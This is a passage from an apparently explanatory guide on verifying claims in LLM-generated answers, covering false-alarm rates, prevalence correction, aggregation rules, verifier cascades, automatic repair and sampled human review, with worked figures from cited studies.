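Two of every three flags are false alarms, even though both error rates look respectable, because faithful claims outnumber unfaithful ones 32 to 1. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would leave about 10 false alarms, and 71% of the flags would be right. If recall rose to 100% but the false positive rate stayed the same, only 38% would be right.

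Real checkers also raise many false alarms. In the cardiology study, 45 to 51% of flags marked true errors, depending on how the system searched the guidelines. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts with human labels for 6,921 claims. The model ranked the claims well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but at every threshold they tried, at least half of its flags were wrong.

| Flag if support is below | Recall | False positive rate | Share of flags that are correct |
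|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 79% | 19% | 46% |
| 0.50 | 86% | 27% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 91% | 39% | 33% |

These answers had already failed an earlier check, so a high share of their claims, 17%, were unsupported. The values in the last column would be even lower for answers with fewer unsupported claims.

False alarms also distort reports about the system as a whole. In the example of 1,000 claims, the checker flags 7.25%, more than twice the true error rate of 3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from medical screening. In terms of recall and false positive rate, it is

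true error rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.0725 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.03, which is correct. But the user only has estimates of the two rates. If the 5% false positive rate comes from 10 false alarms among 200 faithful claims, the true rate could be from about 3 to 9%, so the corrected error rate could be from zero to about 6%. When errors are rare, most of the labelling effort should go into measuring the false positive rate.

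The correction still works if the share of errors differs between the labelled data and the new data, as long as the checker's recall and false positive rate stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that it can give very inaccurate results when these rates change, especially with a weak checker, whose recall is close to its false positive rate. The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, so a small difference magnifies every error in the estimate. Anyone comparing two models should therefore measure the checker's rates separately on each model's answers.

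### From claims to a verdict on the answer

False alarms add up over an answer. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of faithful claims and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one claim in a faithful answer with 20 claims is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

To bring the share of faithful answers that get flagged down to 10%, the checker's false-flag rate per claim would have to be about 0.5%. In practice the mistakes may cluster, for instance because one source is hard to read, and then fewer faithful answers get flagged.

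Recall for whole answers is inflated for the same reason. If one of an answer's 20 claims is wrong and the checker has 80% recall on individual claims, it flags 92 of every 100 such answers. In 12 of those 92, it flags only faithful claims and misses the error.

There are three common ways to combine the results for individual claims. The maximum rule, which MetaRAG uses, takes the most suspicious claim's score. The mean rule averages the scores. The any-contradiction rule flags the answer if at least one claim is contradicted, but lets unsupported claims pass. In these invented answers, 19 of 20 claims have a suspicion score of 0.10.

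| The remaining claim | Maximum | Mean | Any contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| faithful, but wrongly scored 0.60 as unsupported | 0.60 | 0.125 | pass |
| a reversal, scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.143 | flag |
| an invented detail, scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.143 | pass |

The mean hardly changes, so it is useful for tracking a system over months but not for judging one answer. The maximum finds both errors, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would also flag the faithful answer. The any-contradiction rule raises fewer false alarms. If the checker wrongly labels 1% of faithful claims as contradicted, the rule flags 18% of faithful 20-claim answers instead of 64%. This rule suits a system that may add background knowledge, but not one that should report only what a contract contains.

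The highest score in an answer is the best default for deciding whether someone should look at that answer. Its threshold should be calibrated on whole answers, using the highest score from each answer labelled unfaithful. Long answers have more chances of a high score, so a user whose answers vary a lot in length may need separate thresholds for short and long ones.

### Running cheap checks first

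A low-compute verifier that runs first should settle a claim only when its confidence is very high. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a system that accepts an NLI model's verdict only when its confidence is above 0.99. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia, those verdicts were right 98.5% of the time and covered about 40% of the claims. Accuracy fell to about 68% when confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95. On scientific claims, accuracy was only 90% even above 0.99, so the cutoff needs testing on the user's own material.

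*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested the idea with a recent large model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both researchers work for a company that sells claim verification. On 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, they compared Jev, a cheap decision model, with Astra, and then with a cascade that passed Jev's least confident verdicts to Astra.

| | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost of 1,000 claims |
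|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade, 30% sent to Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

Jev, Astra and the cascade are indistinguishable in balanced accuracy, but Jev accepts many more unsupported claims than Astra, and the cascade falls in between. Sending Astra a similar share of claims chosen at random cost $2.81 and was about as accurate as the cascade, so Jev's confidence was little help in identifying its mistakes.

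The study also shows why the threshold must not be chosen on the test data. The cascade seemed to reach 75.8% at a cost of $1.62 when Do Rosario and Atef chose the threshold on the same 495 claims they scored. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) goes further and sets the thresholds in a chain of judges to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people.

It is sensible to start with a program that looks for names and numbers in the answer that don't appear in the source, since this takes almost no compute. The small verifier runs next, and its verdict on a claim is final only at a confidence level that the test set has shown to be safe. Claims about who did what to whom also need a swap test or role questions. The large model checks the remaining claims, and a person reviews any claims on which the verifiers disagree.

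Claims on which two models disagree are a good use of a human reviewer's time. In the cardiology study, a second model disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims. The doctor found three of those 11 wrong (27%), compared with two of 89 others (2%). This is a large difference, though it is based on small numbers.

Repeating a check can also find more errors. A single run of the cardiology checker caught 36 to 41% of the known errors, and three runs together caught 71 to 80%. Both ranges overstate true recall, because the known errors were only those that some run had flagged. Each extra run can also add false alarms.

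### What to do with each verdict

| Verdict | First step | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | keep the claim | – |
| Contradicted | confirm with a second verifier, then correct the claim from the passage | remove it, or ask a person if the point matters |
| Not supported | search for more passages and test again | remove the claim or mark it as unsupported |
| Verifiers disagree | ask a person | – |

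Another search is less useful for a contradicted claim, unless the source might have been amended.

Automatic correction is risky when most flags are false alarms. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite each flagged claim up to three times, until the verifier no longer flagged it. Of the 49 real errors that the verifier still flagged in the final answers, 17 came from the rewriting. In 15 cases, the verifier had flagged a correct claim and the rewrite made it wrong. Other claims survived only in a weaker form, which is safe but loses information.

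Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair 916 answers that a detector had flagged: deleting each unsupported claim, replacing it with text from the source, and rewriting it. One summary mentioned a possible 15-year sentence, which the source supported, and an arrest date, which it did not. Deleting the claim removed both, while rewriting it kept "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement sometimes failed badly, as when it swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambience for a complaint about the menu.

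Deletion kept 64% of the text, and rewriting kept 80%. Llama 3.1, one of three models used to judge the results, flagged unsupported content in 91% of answers before repair, 65% after deletion and 71% after rewriting. The other two models ranked the methods in the same order. The exact figures are unreliable, because all three models also flagged unsupported content in at least 74% of the answers that people had labelled clean. The repairs also changed 83.5% of those clean answers.

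A checker that edits answers should test every rewrite against the source and keep the original so that a person can undo the change. For claims about contracts or drug doses, it is better to show the flagged claim next to the source passage and let the reader decide.

### Checking only some of the claims

People can rarely check every claim, so a reviewer may pick a few and approve the answer if they are all fine. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, published in October, calculate how much such a pass shows. Suppose an answer has *n* claims and the reviewer checks *b* of them at random. If *f* claims are wrong, the chance that the reviewer misses them all is

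q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. If *p* is the chance, before checking, that the answer has no errors, then after a pass it is

p / [p + (1 − p) × q]

If a flawed answer has two wrong claims among 40 and five claims are checked at random, its chance of passing, q, is 0.76. If the answer had a 50% chance of being sound before the check, a pass raises that only to 57%. With ten claims instead of 40, passing five checks would raise it to 82%. Adding true statements to a flawed answer therefore makes it more likely to pass the same number of checks, so a pass is weaker evidence that the answer is sound.

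Reaching 80% takes five checks for an answer with ten claims and 40 checks for an answer with 80 claims. Reaching 90% takes seven checks for the shorter answer and 53 for the longer one. The number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the number of claims, so limiting the length of answers may help more than checking a slightly larger sample.

The formula assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. With the imperfect checker from the earlier example, which has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, a pass on five of 40 claims would raise the chance from 50% to only 55%. The formula also assumes that the reviewer picks claims at random, but a reviewer can do better by starting with the claims that matter most, that verifiers disagree on, or that state who did what to whom. Every review should still include a few accepted claims picked at random. Combined over hundreds of answers,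 the results for these claims give a running estimate of what the checker misses, which a sample from one answer can't provide.
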